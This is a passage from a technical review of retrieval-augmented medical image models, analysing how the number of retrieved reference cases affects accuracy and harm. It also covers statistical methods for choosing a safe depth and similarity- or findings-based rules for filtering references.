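With text search, accuracy rose each time references were added. With image search, it levelled off after five references on the chest X-rays and never reached the starting accuracy on the tumor slides. The other two image encoders gave the same result on the slides. So adding more references helped when they were good, but it did not make up for poor quality.

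The text-search results are hard to apply to a new X-ray. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the prompt included the new patient's own report as well as the image, and text search used that report to find similar cases. A system that helps a radiologist has to work before that report is written.

Part of the gain may also come from the model learning how to word its answer. For the tumor slides, Zhan and colleagues also report the macro-averaged F1 score, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. One text-matched example chosen with another encoder, BioBERT, raised this score from 0.12 to 0.85, while accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 83.7%. A model that is right 78.5% of the time on five tumor types can't have an average F1 of 0.12 over those five labels, so the average probably included many labels that the model had worded differently or made up, each scoring zero. A single example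 would be enough to show the model the expected wording, whether or not it helped identify the tumor.

Another weakness of the chest X-ray accuracies is that 1,197 of the 1,498 cases were normal. A program that always answered "normal" would have scored 79.9%, slightly more than the model did without examples. This doesn't invalidate the later gains, but most of the correct answers concern healthy patients. With ten image-matched examples, the macro-averaged F1 was only 0.59, so the model did much worse on the rarer diagnoses than its 91.7% accuracy suggests.

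### One to five references, and studies with a fixed depth

*TemMed-Bench*, which comes closer to ordinary retrieval, tested HealthGPT and GPT-4o on yes/no questions with one to five references. Going from one reference to five raised accuracy by 6.6% for GPT-4o and 2.37% for HealthGPT. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but either way GPT-4o would end up close to HealthGPT's 72%, at about 69% or 71%. For each number of references, using both images and reports gave higher accuracy than using reports alone.

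The researchers conclude that models that handle several images better gain more from additional references. A majority effect could also explain this result. GPT-4o had answered better from one reference alone than from the patient's images alone, so perhaps five references led it to give less weight to its own poor reading of those images. Giving the model five reports from random patients would test this explanation, since they would provide the usual answers to such questions without any information from similar images.

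The archive in *TemMed-Bench* contained other visits by some test patients. For 185 of the 2,000 questions, the best match was another visit by the same patient. With one reference, excluding the patient's own visits lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 points. The effect could be somewhat larger with five references, because those visits have more chances to enter the prompt.

Mazor and Hope did not compare depths in this way, but their results show how much the choice among a few references can matter. CLARE retrieves four references and gives each its own prompt, so order and prompt length play no part. Before they trained the retriever, the four references led to more than one answer for these shares of cases:

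| Task | Qwen2-VL (7B) | Pixtral (12B) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 3% | 16% |
| Skin lesions | 51% | 13% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 15% | 16% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 50% | 66% |
| Eye photographs, 14 findings | 93% | 70% |
| VQA-RAD questions | 12% | 7% |
| SLAKE questions | 16% | 8% |

If all four references lead to the same answer, CLARE's averaging gives that answer whether it uses one, two or four of them. If they disagree, the answer may depend on how many are used. The highest shares partly reflect the number of findings the model had to judge at once, because a change in any of them can count as a different answer. But the share also differed greatly between Qwen2-VL and Pixtral on the same skin lesions, so it depends on the model as well as the task.

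Chu and colleagues gave RadFM five references and LLaVA three, and limited LLaVA's prompt to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The two models were trained differently, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of references. Testing RadFM with one, three and five references would have shown whether its sharp rise in "yes" answers began with the first reference or built up gradually.

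### Finding more without answering better

Experiments with text alone can separate steps that image studies usually measure together. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave FLAN-T5-base, a small language model, two to five passages for each of 500 general-knowledge questions. The scores are averages over several settings:

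| Passages | Source passage found | Answer present in prompt | F1 of the model's answer | Average prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 | 242 tokens |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 | 341 tokens |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 | 425 tokens |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 | 470 tokens |

Retrieval improved at every step, but the answers got worse after three passages. Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the model or that some of it was cut off. The second explanation seems quite likely, because the model accepted only 512 tokens and the question came after the passages. If the program cut overlong prompts from the end, as such programs commonly do, it would have removed some of the questions. A model with a much larger limit might not show the same decline. But radiology reports are long, and images take up tokens too, so anyone who tests a high k should first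 check that the whole prompt reaches the model.

For search agents, which are language models that write their own queries and choose which results to open, finding more of the needed documents may do little to improve accuracy. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested two agents on 100 difficult questions each, after telling them a wrong answer. When each search returned 20 results instead of 5, the share of needed documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0), so a moderate gain or loss in accuracy is still possible.

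Part of the reason may be that the agents did not open more of the useful pages (estimated change −1.0 point, −7.0 to 5.0). When Pagadala and colleagues put a decisive passage directly into the prompt on a smaller set of 25 or 26 questions, accuracy rose by 57.1 points for one agent and 26.0 for the other compared with unaided search. A medical system already puts its references into the prompt, so unopened pages aren't a problem, but it can still find a helpful report and fail to use it.

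The two agents also differed in ways that the small average change doesn't show. With 20 results, one gave the suggested wrong answer 7 points more often (0 to 15), and the other gave it 12 points less often (3 to 21). Retrieving more results may therefore have made this error more common in one agent and less common in the other.

Small changes are common in medical text retrieval too. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (June 2026) tested five language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of biomedical questions, using four retrieval methods and four collections of source texts. Retrieval brought small and inconsistent gains, typically within 1 to 2 points. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of retriever or source texts.

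Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is the models' limited ability to use what the search finds. They may well be right, but gains of 1 to 2 points could also result from many corrections largely offset by new errors, as seems to have happened with Xia and colleagues' 1.7-point gain on IU-Xray.

### What an accuracy curve can show

None of these medical image studies publishes B(k) and H(k) separately for several depths, although others may do so. Their accuracy curves still put limits on the harmful rate. It can't exceed the share of answers that are right without references or the share that are wrong with them, and if accuracy falls, it must be at least as large as the fall. With A(k) for accuracy at depth k,

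$$\max\bigl(0,\;A(0)-A(k)\bigr)\;\le\;H(k)\;\le\;\min\bigl(A(0),\;1-A(k)\bigr)$$

For image search in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the limits are:

| Cases | Examples | Accuracy | Possible harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1 | 86.6% | 0 to 13.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 5 | 91.7% | 0 to 8.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 10 | 91.7% | 0 to 8.3% |
| Tumor slides | 5 | 75.6% | 3.0% to 24.5% |

High accuracy limits harm, since few answers can be harmed when few are wrong. But rising accuracy doesn't show that harm is falling. As the number of examples grew from one to five, the harmful rate on chest X-rays could have fallen from 13.4% to zero or risen from zero to 8.3%.

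A flat curve doesn't show what happened to individual patients either. Going from five image-matched examples to ten changed the number of correct chest X-ray diagnoses from 1,374 to 1,373. That could mean that one right answer became wrong, or that 125 right answers became wrong and 124 wrong ones became right. Some of these changes would be random anyway, because the model chose its words partly by chance.

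Pagadala and colleagues tested the effect of wrong suggestions, not the number of references, but their results show why it helps to count lost and gained answers separately. They put a confident wrong answer into the conversation and then gave the models passages containing the right one. One model lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 on 285 questions, so its accuracy alone would not show that anything had changed. Another lost 102 and gained 18 on 523 questions.

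The number of references that gives the highest accuracy can also be a bad choice if harm matters more than missed help. In the extreme version of the simple model, with an accuracy of 50% without references, one reference raises accuracy by 7.5 points and has a harmful rate of 7.5%. Accuracy peaks at four references, 14.1 points above the start, but the harmful rate is then 23.9%, more than three times as high as with one reference.

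Researchers who have kept the answers from each depth can calculate both rates without running the model again, by comparing each question's answer at depth k with its answer at k = 0. Cao and colleagues' retrieval size robustness compares answers across depths but leaves out k = 0, so it can't replace these rates.

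## Choosing one depth with a statistical guarantee

If a hospital measures its system's error rate at several depths and picks the depth with the lowest rate, that rate is usually low partly by luck. Suppose ten depths all have a true error rate of 20%, and the hospital tests each on 300 cases. If the ten results varied independently, the lowest would be about 16.4% on average. The effect is smaller in practice because the hospital would test every depth on the same cases, but an observed 16% still doesn't prove that the true rate is below 20%.

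Xia and colleagues built a check for this into *RULE*. The check uses a method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) that applies to any trained model that still has a setting to choose. It works however the error rate changes with the setting, which suits k because errors can become rarer with the first few references and more common after that.

Simpler methods need a loss that moves in only one direction as the setting changes. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses one such method to limit invented statements, which depend on a single threshold. It uses Learn then Test to limit omissions, where two settings have to be chosen together. MAPIE's *Risk Control*, the guide to a software library for such methods, also lists Learn then Test as the option for risks that can both rise and fall.

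### Testing one depth

The hospital needs a calibration set of labelled cases that are not used for training or final testing. Before looking at any results, it fixes the candidate depths and two numbers, α and δ. The risk limit, α, is the highest error rate it will accept, and δ is the highest probability it will accept of approving a depth whose true error rate is above α.

For each depth, the hospital measures the share of the n calibration questions that the model answers wrongly, R̂(k). It then assumes the worst, that the true error rate R(k) is above α, and calculates a p-value: an upper limit on how often luck alone would produce an error rate as low as the observed one. Xia and colleagues use two formulas from *Learn then Test* and take the smaller result:

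$$p_1=\exp\bigl\{-n\,h\bigl(\min(\hat R(k),\alpha),\,\alpha\bigr)\bigr\},\qquad h(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

$$p_2=e\cdot \Pr\bigl[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat R(k)\rceil\bigr]$$

The function h measures how far apart two error rates are, and it is zero when they are equal. If the observed rate is at or above α, p₁ is therefore 1 and the depth can't pass. In the other formula, Bin(n, α) is the number of errors that a system with a true error rate of exactly α would make on n questions. The formula gives e (about 2.718) times the probability that such a system would make no more errors than the hospital observed. Taking the smaller of the two p-values is valid here, though it normally wouldn't be, because both formulas are upper limits on the same probability.

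The factor e keeps the formula valid for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the share of findings that a report misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop the factor when an answer can only be right or wrong, as with yes/no questions. Xia and colleagues keep it, so their test is slightly stricter than necessary.

Suppose α is 20%, the model gets 15% of the calibration questions wrong at some depth, and the hospital is considering ten depths with δ = 0.10. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for testing many depths, divides δ by the number of depths, so each p-value has to be 0.01 or lower.

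| Calibration questions | Errors | p₁ | p₂ | Passes at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45 | 0.081 | 0.043 | No |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.00023 | 0.00007 | Yes |

The observed error rate is the same in both rows, but 300 questions are too few to rule out luck. At this error rate, the depth would pass with roughly 460 questions, or with about 360 if the hospital dropped the factor e.

The same calculation can also start from the observed error rate and give the lowest limit it supports. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) did this for text-only language models, with the number of retrieved examples as one of the settings. For a single depth and δ = 0.10, an observed error rate of 15% supports a limit of about 19.2% with 300 questions and about 17.2% with 1,000. A hospital can use this version to find out how safe a depth is before committing to a limit.

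### Testing many depths

If the hospital corrects properly for the number of depths, the set of depths that pass, Λ̂, has the following guarantee:

$$\Pr\Bigl[\max_{k\in\hat\Lambda}R(k)\le\alpha\Bigr]\ge 1-\delta$$

For δ = 0.10, there is at least a 90% chance that every approved depth has a true error rate of α or less. This probability comes from the random draw of calibration cases. If 100 similar hospitals each ran the procedure on their own cases, at most about ten should approve a depth whose true error rate exceeds α. Because the guarantee covers all the approved depths at once, the hospital can choose any of them, such as the one with the lowest observed error.

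Bonferroni's correction is wasteful when neighboring depths behave alike. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the waste by testing the depths in an order chosen beforehand. Each depth gets the full δ, but the testing stops at the first failure. An unsafe depth can then win approval only if the first unsafe depth in the sequence passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most δ. The table shows invented results for the first five of ten depths, each tested on 1,000 questions with α = 20%:

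| k | Errors | p-value | Bonferroni (0.01) | Fixed sequence (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.0019 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 150 | 0.00007 | passes | passes |
| 3 | 170 | 0.024 | fails | passes |
| 4 | 190 | 0.62 | fails | fails |
| 5 | 170 | 0.024 | fails | not tested |

Fixed-sequence testing approves k = 3, which Bonferroni does not, but it stops before testing k = 5, where the model made no more errors than at k = 3. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, with δ split between them. If the hospital had started at both k = 1 and k = 5, each depth would have needed a p-value of 0.05 or lower, and k = 5 would have passed as well. The order and the starting points must not depend on the calibration results.

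*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version. Its system answers text questions without retrieval if the model seems certain enough, tries again with retrieved documents if it doesn't, and declines to answer if it is still uncertain. The two certainty thresholds form a large grid of combinations, so Bonferroni would leave very little of δ for each. The procedure instead concentrates δ on one promising combination. When a combination passes, its share of δ goes to more permissive neighbors, which can then pass more easily.

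In tests with two language models, Jia and colleagues randomly split their data 100 times with δ = 0.10. The error rate on the test half exceeded the limit in fewer than 10% of the splits, consistent with the guarantee, and the system answered more questions than with Bonferroni.

### What calibration achieved in *RULE*

Xia and colleagues report what calibrating k did for LLaVA-Med-1.5 without any preference tuning:

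| Collection | No references | Plain retrieval | Calibrated k | Gain over plain retrieval | Gain over no references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 75.47% | 77.15% | 78.62% | +1.47 | +3.15 |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.03% | 66.21% | 80.61% | +14.40 | +17.58 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 75.79% | 67.35% | 76.54% | +9.19 | +0.75 |

Calibration helped on all three collections, but on MIMIC-CXR it did little more than undo the damage from plain retrieval. With calibrated retrieval, the model answered 26 more of the 3,470 questions correctly than it did with no references. If references changed the result on more than about 175 questions (5%), a gain of that size could easily be luck. Plain retrieval seems to have changed far more than that, so calibrated retrieval may be no better here than no retrieval.

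The 14-point gain on the eye images is large enough to be a little suspicious. The usual depth may have been a very bad choice for long ophthalmology notes. But beam search alone, without any references, raised this model's accuracy even more, so if the calibrated and plain runs chose words differently, that could also explain much of the gain. Xia and colleagues don't report which depths they compared, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

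Calibration also helped after preference tuning, by 3.77 points on IU-Xray, 2.31 on the eye images and 3.78 on MIMIC-CXR. The much smaller gain on the eye images suggests that the tuned model was less sensitive to the number of references for those images.

These results show that the choice of k matters, but they don't test the guarantee. Xia and colleagues give no values for α or δ, and they write that in practice they chose k on validation data "to minimize factuality risk". That is compatible with *Learn then Test* if they first discarded the depths that failed its test. If they just took the depth with the fewest errors, there was no guarantee, although the accuracies in the table are still fair because they come from separate test sets. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns against treating a target error rate as a guarantee when no test supports it.

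We can estimate what the procedure would have approved by treating the test results as a calibration set. With a 20% error limit, the calibrated depth would fail on IU-Xray (21.4% errors) and MIMIC-CXR (23.5%). On the eye images, the error rate was 19.4%, below the limit, but even with 4,285 questions the p-value would be about 0.45, too high to pass. With preference tuning as well, error rates were 12% to 16%, and all three collections would pass easily if the questions were independent.

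### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee in *RULE* assumes that at least one depth is approved, but the procedure can end with none. Using no references may not help, because the model may exceed the error limit at k = 0 too. If no depth is approved, the hospital needs more calibration cases, a better system or a higher limit. If it raises the limit after seeing the results, it should test the new limit on new cases, because otherwise it is choosing the limit to fit the data.

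More seriously for this use, *RULE* limits all errors together, without separating those that references cause from those the model would have made anyway. Suppose the model makes 18% errors with one reference, with 2% of all questions harmed, and 15% errors with five references, with 10% harmed. Both depths could pass a 20% limit, and a hospital that picks the lower error rate would choose five references, which cause five times the harm. Harmed answers are errors, so a 20% limit on errors also limits H(k) to 20%, but that limit is very loose. Even at the calibrated depths in *RULE*, the published accuracies are consistent with a harmful rate anywhere from zero to about 19% on the eye images and 23% on MIMIC-CXR.

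The guarantee also assumes that the calibration cases are exchangeable with future ones, meaning that a new patient could just as well have been in the calibration set. (The proofs in *Learn then Test* and *RULE* make the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are drawn independently from the same population.) A new X-ray machine, a different mix of patients, an updated model or a new encoder can break this assumption.

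Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much a statistical guarantee can weaken when the data change. Their system selects retrieved passages that support or contradict a claim. The guarantee is that selections will include at least one correct passage at a target rate, provided that the search found one. The system met the target on claims from the same source as the calibration data, but fell short by up to 12.7 percentage points on claims from another collection. Calibrating separately for different groups of claims closed much of the gap for supporting passages.

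Kang and colleagues extend their bound to future data that differ from the calibration data by a limited amount. To use this, a hospital would have to say in advance how large the difference could be, which is hard to know for next year's patients.

### Several questions from one patient

In the test sets for *RULE*, each image comes with four to six questions on average. If the calibration sets are similar, the p-values are too small, because answers about the same patient are not independent. For example, the 1,000 questions on which one depth passed with 150 errors might have come from 200 patients, with five questions each. In the extreme case where each patient's answers are all right or all wrong, the test has only 200 independent cases, with 30 errors. The p-value is then about 0.12 instead of 0.00007, and the depth fails even if it is the only one tested.

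Keeping each patient entirely in the calibration set or entirely in the test set doesn't fix this. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of automatic checks on passport-style photographs, makes the same point about people who contribute many images, typically 14 or 15 each in its data. When the researchers used at most three calibration images per person, the system caught 92% of the faulty photographs, the same as with a random sample of equal size. But the random sample also had about three images per person, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference. The researchers leave a formal guarantee for clustered data to future work.

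One practical fix is to count patients instead of questions. The hospital can use each patient's share of wrong answers as the loss, with n as the number of patients. This loss can be any fraction between 0 and 1, and the factor e is there to handle such fractions. The fix only works if the patients are independent, and it changes the target slightly, because every patient has equal weight regardless of how many questions she has.

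An average over all patients can still hide poor results for one group, such as patients with normal X-rays. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of surgical videos, therefore certifies the error rate for particular groups as well as for all videos. These groups include videos on which experts disagreed and videos from certain countries and equipment vendors. Each group needs enough cases of its own, and the researchers included only vendors and countries with at least 60 relevant training videos.

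Requiring one setting to be safe for every group can make it stricter than some groups need. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) tested this requirement on 2,428 retinal images, with a risk limit of 0.10 for each group. The severe cases determined the cutoff for everyone, and the risk for the mildest grade fell to 0.002, far below the limit. The paper notes that the images could not be confirmed to come from independent patients. With reference cases, healthy patients might determine k. A strict limit on harm to them could push k to zero for everyone, including patients with disease whom references would have helped.

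### Putting the limit on harm

The test works for any loss between 0 and 1, so a hospital can apply it directly to harm. If the loss is 1 for each harmed question and 0 for every other question, the average loss is H(k).

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) came close to this with text-only models in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. Their loss is the model's error with extra context minus its error without it. For right-or-wrong answers, the loss is 1 when the context turns a right answer wrong, −1 when it turns a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. Its average is H − B, the net loss of accuracy. They also tested a version that replaces every −1 with 0, whose average is the harmful rate.

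Wynn and colleagues prefer the net version because it lets the system benefit from helpful context and is less conservative. With a limit of 5%, the models ran an average of 53% fewer layers under the net version than under the harm-only version. The harm-only version seems safer for a hospital, since a limit on net loss allows any amount of harm as long as the help offsets it.

Their method chooses how confident the model must be to stop at an intermediate layer, before the context has had its full effect. If the model isn't confident enough at any layer, the method uses the model's answer without context. It doesn't choose the number of references, so using the same test to choose k for a medical vision-language model would extend both their work and *RULE*, and neither study tried it.

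The extension has one big advantage over a limit on total error, because k = 0 always passes. An answer without references can't be harmed by them, so H(0) is zero by definition and needs no test. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) calls this kind of fallback exact-safe. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses the same idea to reduce computation. It starts with a slow, thorough model, whose loss relative to itself is zero, and sends more and more questions to a faster model until the test fails. On one benchmark with a tolerance of 0.08, the average loss was 0.06 and the system used over 40% fewer tokens.

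For reference cases, the hospital would start from k = 0 and test k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here are invented results on 1,000 independent questions, with a 5% limit on harm and δ = 0.10. The p-values use the binomial probability without the factor e:

| k | Helped | Harmed | Net gain | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 18 | 22 | below 0.0001 | passes |
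| 2 | 72 | 31 | 41 | 0.002 | passes |
| 3 | 95 | 39 | 56 | 0.060 | passes |
| 4 | 110 | 52 | 58 | 0.65 | fails |

The hospital would choose k = 3. Using four references would give two more correct answers overall, but it would also harm 13 more answers. A depth passes only if it harms at most 40 of the 1,000 answers, or 34 with a Bonferroni correction for ten depths. The harmful rates derived from the plain-retrieval results in *RULE*, about 11% to 19%, would fail by a wide margin.

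A hospital can limit harm and total error together. *Learn then Test* allows this by giving each depth the larger of its two p-values, so a depth passes only if it meets both limits. Jia and colleagues used this rule to limit both wrong answers and the frequency of retrieval. If the hospital limits total error, however, it needs to test k = 0 like any other depth.

Very strict limits on harm need a lot of data. To show that H(k) is at most 1%, a hospital needs 230 questions with no harmed answers if it tests the depths in a fixed sequence, or 459 if it uses Bonferroni for ten depths. Random changes in the model's answers make a strict limit even harder to meet. If they alone produce an apparent harmful rate of 2.5%, as in the earlier example, a 1% limit will probably rule out every depth except zero. The hospital could reduce this problem by running the model several times and counting a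 question as harmed only if most of the answers get worse, but it would then have to use the majority answer for real patients too.

The limit on H(k) also applies to an average over good and bad references. Wynn and colleagues calibrated mainly on an even mixture of helpful and misleading context, and their method kept the average risk for that mixture within the limit. The guarantee did not cover misleading context alone, where even the harm-only version sometimes exceeded the limit. Calibrating separately on misleading cases would solve this only if the system could identify them, and new questions come without a label showing whether their context is helpful or misleading.

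## Choosing references separately for each question

A calibrated depth limits average harm, but it gives every patient the same number of references. The invented patient with the small effusion did best with two references, but another patient might do best with none. Several systems therefore decide for each question which of the retrieved cases to use. The simplest ones rely on the similarity scores that the retriever has already computed.

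### Stopping at a drop in similarity

While building *MMed-RAG*, Xia and colleagues noticed that the scores in a ranked list often fall sharply at some point, after about the ninth report in the example they show. Their rule looks for that point. It goes down the list and compares each score S_i with the next one:

$$u_i=\log\frac{S_i}{S_{i+1}}$$

At the first u_i above a threshold γ, the rule keeps the first i reports and drops the rest. Here is an invented list with γ = 0.2, which means stopping when the next score is at least 18% lower:

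| Rank | Similarity score | Log ratio to the next score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.330 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.40 | |

The rule keeps three reports. For another patient, with the same γ, it might keep one or all five.

Adding this rule to *MMed-RAG*'s retriever raised the question-answering score from 77.12 to 79.56 on IU-Xray and from 72.69 to 75.74 on the eye images of Harvard-FairVLMed. The scores appear to be averages of accuracy, F1 and AUROC, so they don't show how many answers the rule corrected or kept correct. Xia and colleagues report gains of 19.3% and 6.3%, but these are averages of the relative gains in question answering (3.2% and 4.2%) and report writing (35% and 8%), where the scores measure only shared wording.

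The comparison also lacks a useful control, a fixed k that matches the average number of reports the rule keeps. If the rule usually cut the list to three, for example, always using three might have helped just as much.

The rule can go wrong when the top match looks very similar to the patient's image. Suppose the invented patient's first reference, the one with clear lungs, had scored 0.99 and the second 0.80. The log ratio would be 0.21, and the rule would keep only the clear-lung report, even though she has an effusion.

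### Two rules from text search

Text-only systems use similar rules. *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* (Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) proposed Adaptive-k, which needs no threshold. It sorts all candidate passages by score and keeps those above the largest gap between neighboring scores. It ignores the lowest-scoring 10% when looking for this gap, to avoid a cut near the end of the list. It then adds the next five passages in case the cut came too early.

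Adaptive-k always finds a largest gap, even in a list where the differences are pure noise, whereas *MMed-RAG*'s rule can fail to find any drop. The five extra passages add little to a list of 1,000, but in a radiology prompt they would equal or outnumber the usual three or five reports.

Adaptive-k also depends heavily on the encoder. On one set of 100 factual questions, it found 71% of the relevant passages with one text encoder and 5.5% with another. Taguchi and colleagues urge caution in using it for medical question answering, where a passage with a low score may still contain critical information.

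Song, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the cut-off less arbitrary in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*. Their method first looks for a bend in the curve of ranked scores. The printed formula for finding it subtracts relative rank from relative score, but this difference is always largest at the first rank, so the actual program presumably does something else. The method then tries many cut-offs around the bend, fits a standard statistical curve for extreme values to the scores below each one, and chooses the cut-off with the best fit. The idea is that irrelevant passages produce a smooth tail, and relevant ones left in the tail spoil the fit.

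On three question sets, this method kept 94% to 95% of the relevant passages, while Adaptive-k kept 64% to 76%. Its answers were also right more often on average (61.6% against 57.8%). But only about 51% of the passages it kept were relevant. On one question set, a different setting lowered recall from 94.25% to 86.04% and raised precision only from 50.60% to 50.89%. By a rough calculation, about 48% of the passages this removed were relevant, almost the same share as among those it kept. The cut-off therefore did little to separate relevant from irrelevant passages, and keeping every candidate might have worked about as well.

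Neither method fits a short list of reference cases. Song and colleagues warn that their separation becomes unclear when the scores overlap heavily or the candidate pool is very small. In an archive of 400 studies, their method would consider cut-offs up to 49 ranks on either side of the bend, which is far more cases than a radiology prompt usually holds.

### Does similarity predict harm?

All three rules assume that a lower score means a worse reference. Idoko and colleagues tested a related assumption on their 100 chest X-rays. They sorted the studies by the score of the best match, divided them into four equal groups, and counted how many generated reports contained a retrieval-induced hallucination:

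| Similarity of the best match | Reports with a retrieval-induced hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 80% |
| Second quarter | 80% |
| Third quarter | 60% |
| Highest quarter | 84% |

If anything, the references matched the patient more closely when they caused a hallucination. The best match scored 0.9439 on average in those cases and 0.9413 in the others.

Each group has only 25 studies, so the percentages represent 20, 20, 15 and 21 reports. Differences that large would arise about one time in five if similarity had no effect. A moderate benefit from similarity could also go undetected in a sample this small, especially with only 27 patients. These results are too weak to support Idoko and colleagues' conclusion that gates based on similarity "cannot work". They also tested the level of the best score, whereas *MMed-RAG* uses drops in score within a list and a retriever trained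 on radiology.

Still, the range of the scores suggests why such a rule would struggle with BiomedCLIP. The best matches all scored between 0.860 and 0.979. If every score in a patient's list stayed within that band, the largest possible log ratio would be

$$\log\frac{0.979}{0.860}\approx 0.13$$

and that would require the entire range to fall between two neighboring reports. The log ratios in a list add up to the log ratio of its first and last scores, so all the drops together could not exceed 0.13. With γ = 0.2, the rule would never drop a report.

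The band describes the best matches of different patients, so a lower-ranked report could fall outside it. But lowering γ would not help much. The invented patient's references score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, and the log ratios between consecutive scores are 0.01058 and 0.01070. To keep the two best references and drop the report of an enlarged heart, γ would have to lie between those two ratios.

One medical gate had almost no effect because its confidence scores fell in a narrow range. Kirscher, Koser and Pirk (2026), in *Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA*, built a system for questions with five answer options. A text search scored each option against similar training cases, and the gate replaced the model's answer with the top-scoring option if confidence was high enough. Confidence was the top option's share of the total score, which can't be below 0.20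 with five options. On 200 questions, it ranged from 0.201 to 0.260. The threshold was 0.257, so the gate kept the model's answer 198 times, and accuracy was 94.0% with or without the gate.

Replacing more of the model's answers through that gate would probably have done harm, since the search alone was right on 57.5% of the questions. Kirscher and colleagues report the gate as a negative result. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the gate changed almost no answers, which is a good reason to publish how often a gate changes one.

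### Matching the findings

If similarity doesn't identify the bad references, comparing findings might. Idoko and colleagues simulated a gate that compares the disease labels in each retrieved report with those in the patient's report. Their measure of agreement, J, is the number of findings the two reports share divided by the number of distinct findings across both.

The invented patient has one finding, an effusion. The first reference has no findings, so J = 0. The second lists only an effusion, so J = 1. The third lists an effusion and an enlarged heart, so J = 1/2. A gate that requires J to be at least 0.2 drops the first reference and keeps the other two.

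The simulation measured what the remaining reports would offer the model:

| Rule | Reports kept | Unsupported findings available | Share of true findings covered | Normal X-rays with no abnormal reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three | 3.00 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 4 of 28 |
| Keep the most similar | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 13 of 28 |
| J at least 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 28 of 28 |
| J at least 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 28 of 28 |
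| Only findings the patient has | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 28 of 28 |

With the threshold at 0.2, unsupported findings fell by 61% and the share of true findings covered stayed at 0.60. Idoko and colleagues take this as evidence that the harmful content can be separated from the useful content.

Some of that result follows from the rule itself. Dropping a report that shares no finding with the patient can't reduce coverage, and a report that shares one finding passes the 0.2 threshold if the two reports mention five or fewer different findings in total. Coverage was therefore likely to stay almost the same. An abnormal report can't share a finding with a patient who has none, so the gate protects all 28 normal X-rays by definition. The simulation does show that most of the unsupported findings came from reports with little or nothing in common with the patient.

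Comparing the most similar report with the 0.4 threshold is more informative, because both rules keep about one report per patient. The reports kept by the findings-based rule contained about a third as many unsupported findings and covered more of the true ones. So the retrieved sets contained better references than the top-ranked one.

The strictest rule removes every unsupported finding but also loses more than half the coverage. One reason may be that a report with no findings passes the rule for every patient. For the invented patient, the rule would keep "Lungs are clear" and drop the third report, which correctly reports the effusion. The count of unsupported findings doesn't include this kind of false reassurance.

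None of these findings-based rules can be used in a hospital in their current form, because they need labels from the radiologist's report on the new X-ray, which is the report the system is supposed to help write. The simulation is therefore an oracle test. Idoko and colleagues also didn't generate new reports from the filtered references, so the table shows only what the model could copy.

They tried one replacement for the missing labels. The model drafted a report from the image alone, and the gate compared the references with that draft. Coverage fell to 0.16 because the drafts missed too many findings.

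This failure comes partly from keeping only references that agree with the draft. If the model misses the invented patient's effusion, its draft contains no findings, and the gate drops both references that could have corrected it. References that agree with the draft can confirm what it already contains, but patients whose drafts are wrong need the most help. A gate like this would reduce H(k) largely by giving up B(k).

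Idoko and colleagues propose a separate chest X-ray classifier, which they haven't yet tested. Its errors would affect which references pass the gate. If it detected 80% of true findings, coverage for patients with a single finding would fall from about 0.60 to 0.48. If it had a 5% false-alarm rate for each of 12 abnormalities, and these errors were independent, 46% of healthy patients would get at least one false label. A reference with the same false finding could then pass the gate and seem to confirm it.

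With a very good classifier, the system might not need the references, because it could put the predicted findings straight into the prompt, as Fan and colleagues did with one component of their system. The references would then mainly supply wording and details that the labels leave out, such as the size of an effusion, but those details would describe a different patient.

### Matching the image type and testing the examples

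In *MedICL*, Park and colleagues' first filter uses image type and body part, which are easier to establish than the diagnosis. It keeps examples with the same image type as the question and the same or a neighboring body part. If too few match, it relaxes the body-part requirement, then the image-type requirement. One of their three question collections comes with tags for both properties, and BiomedCLIP assigns them for the other two.

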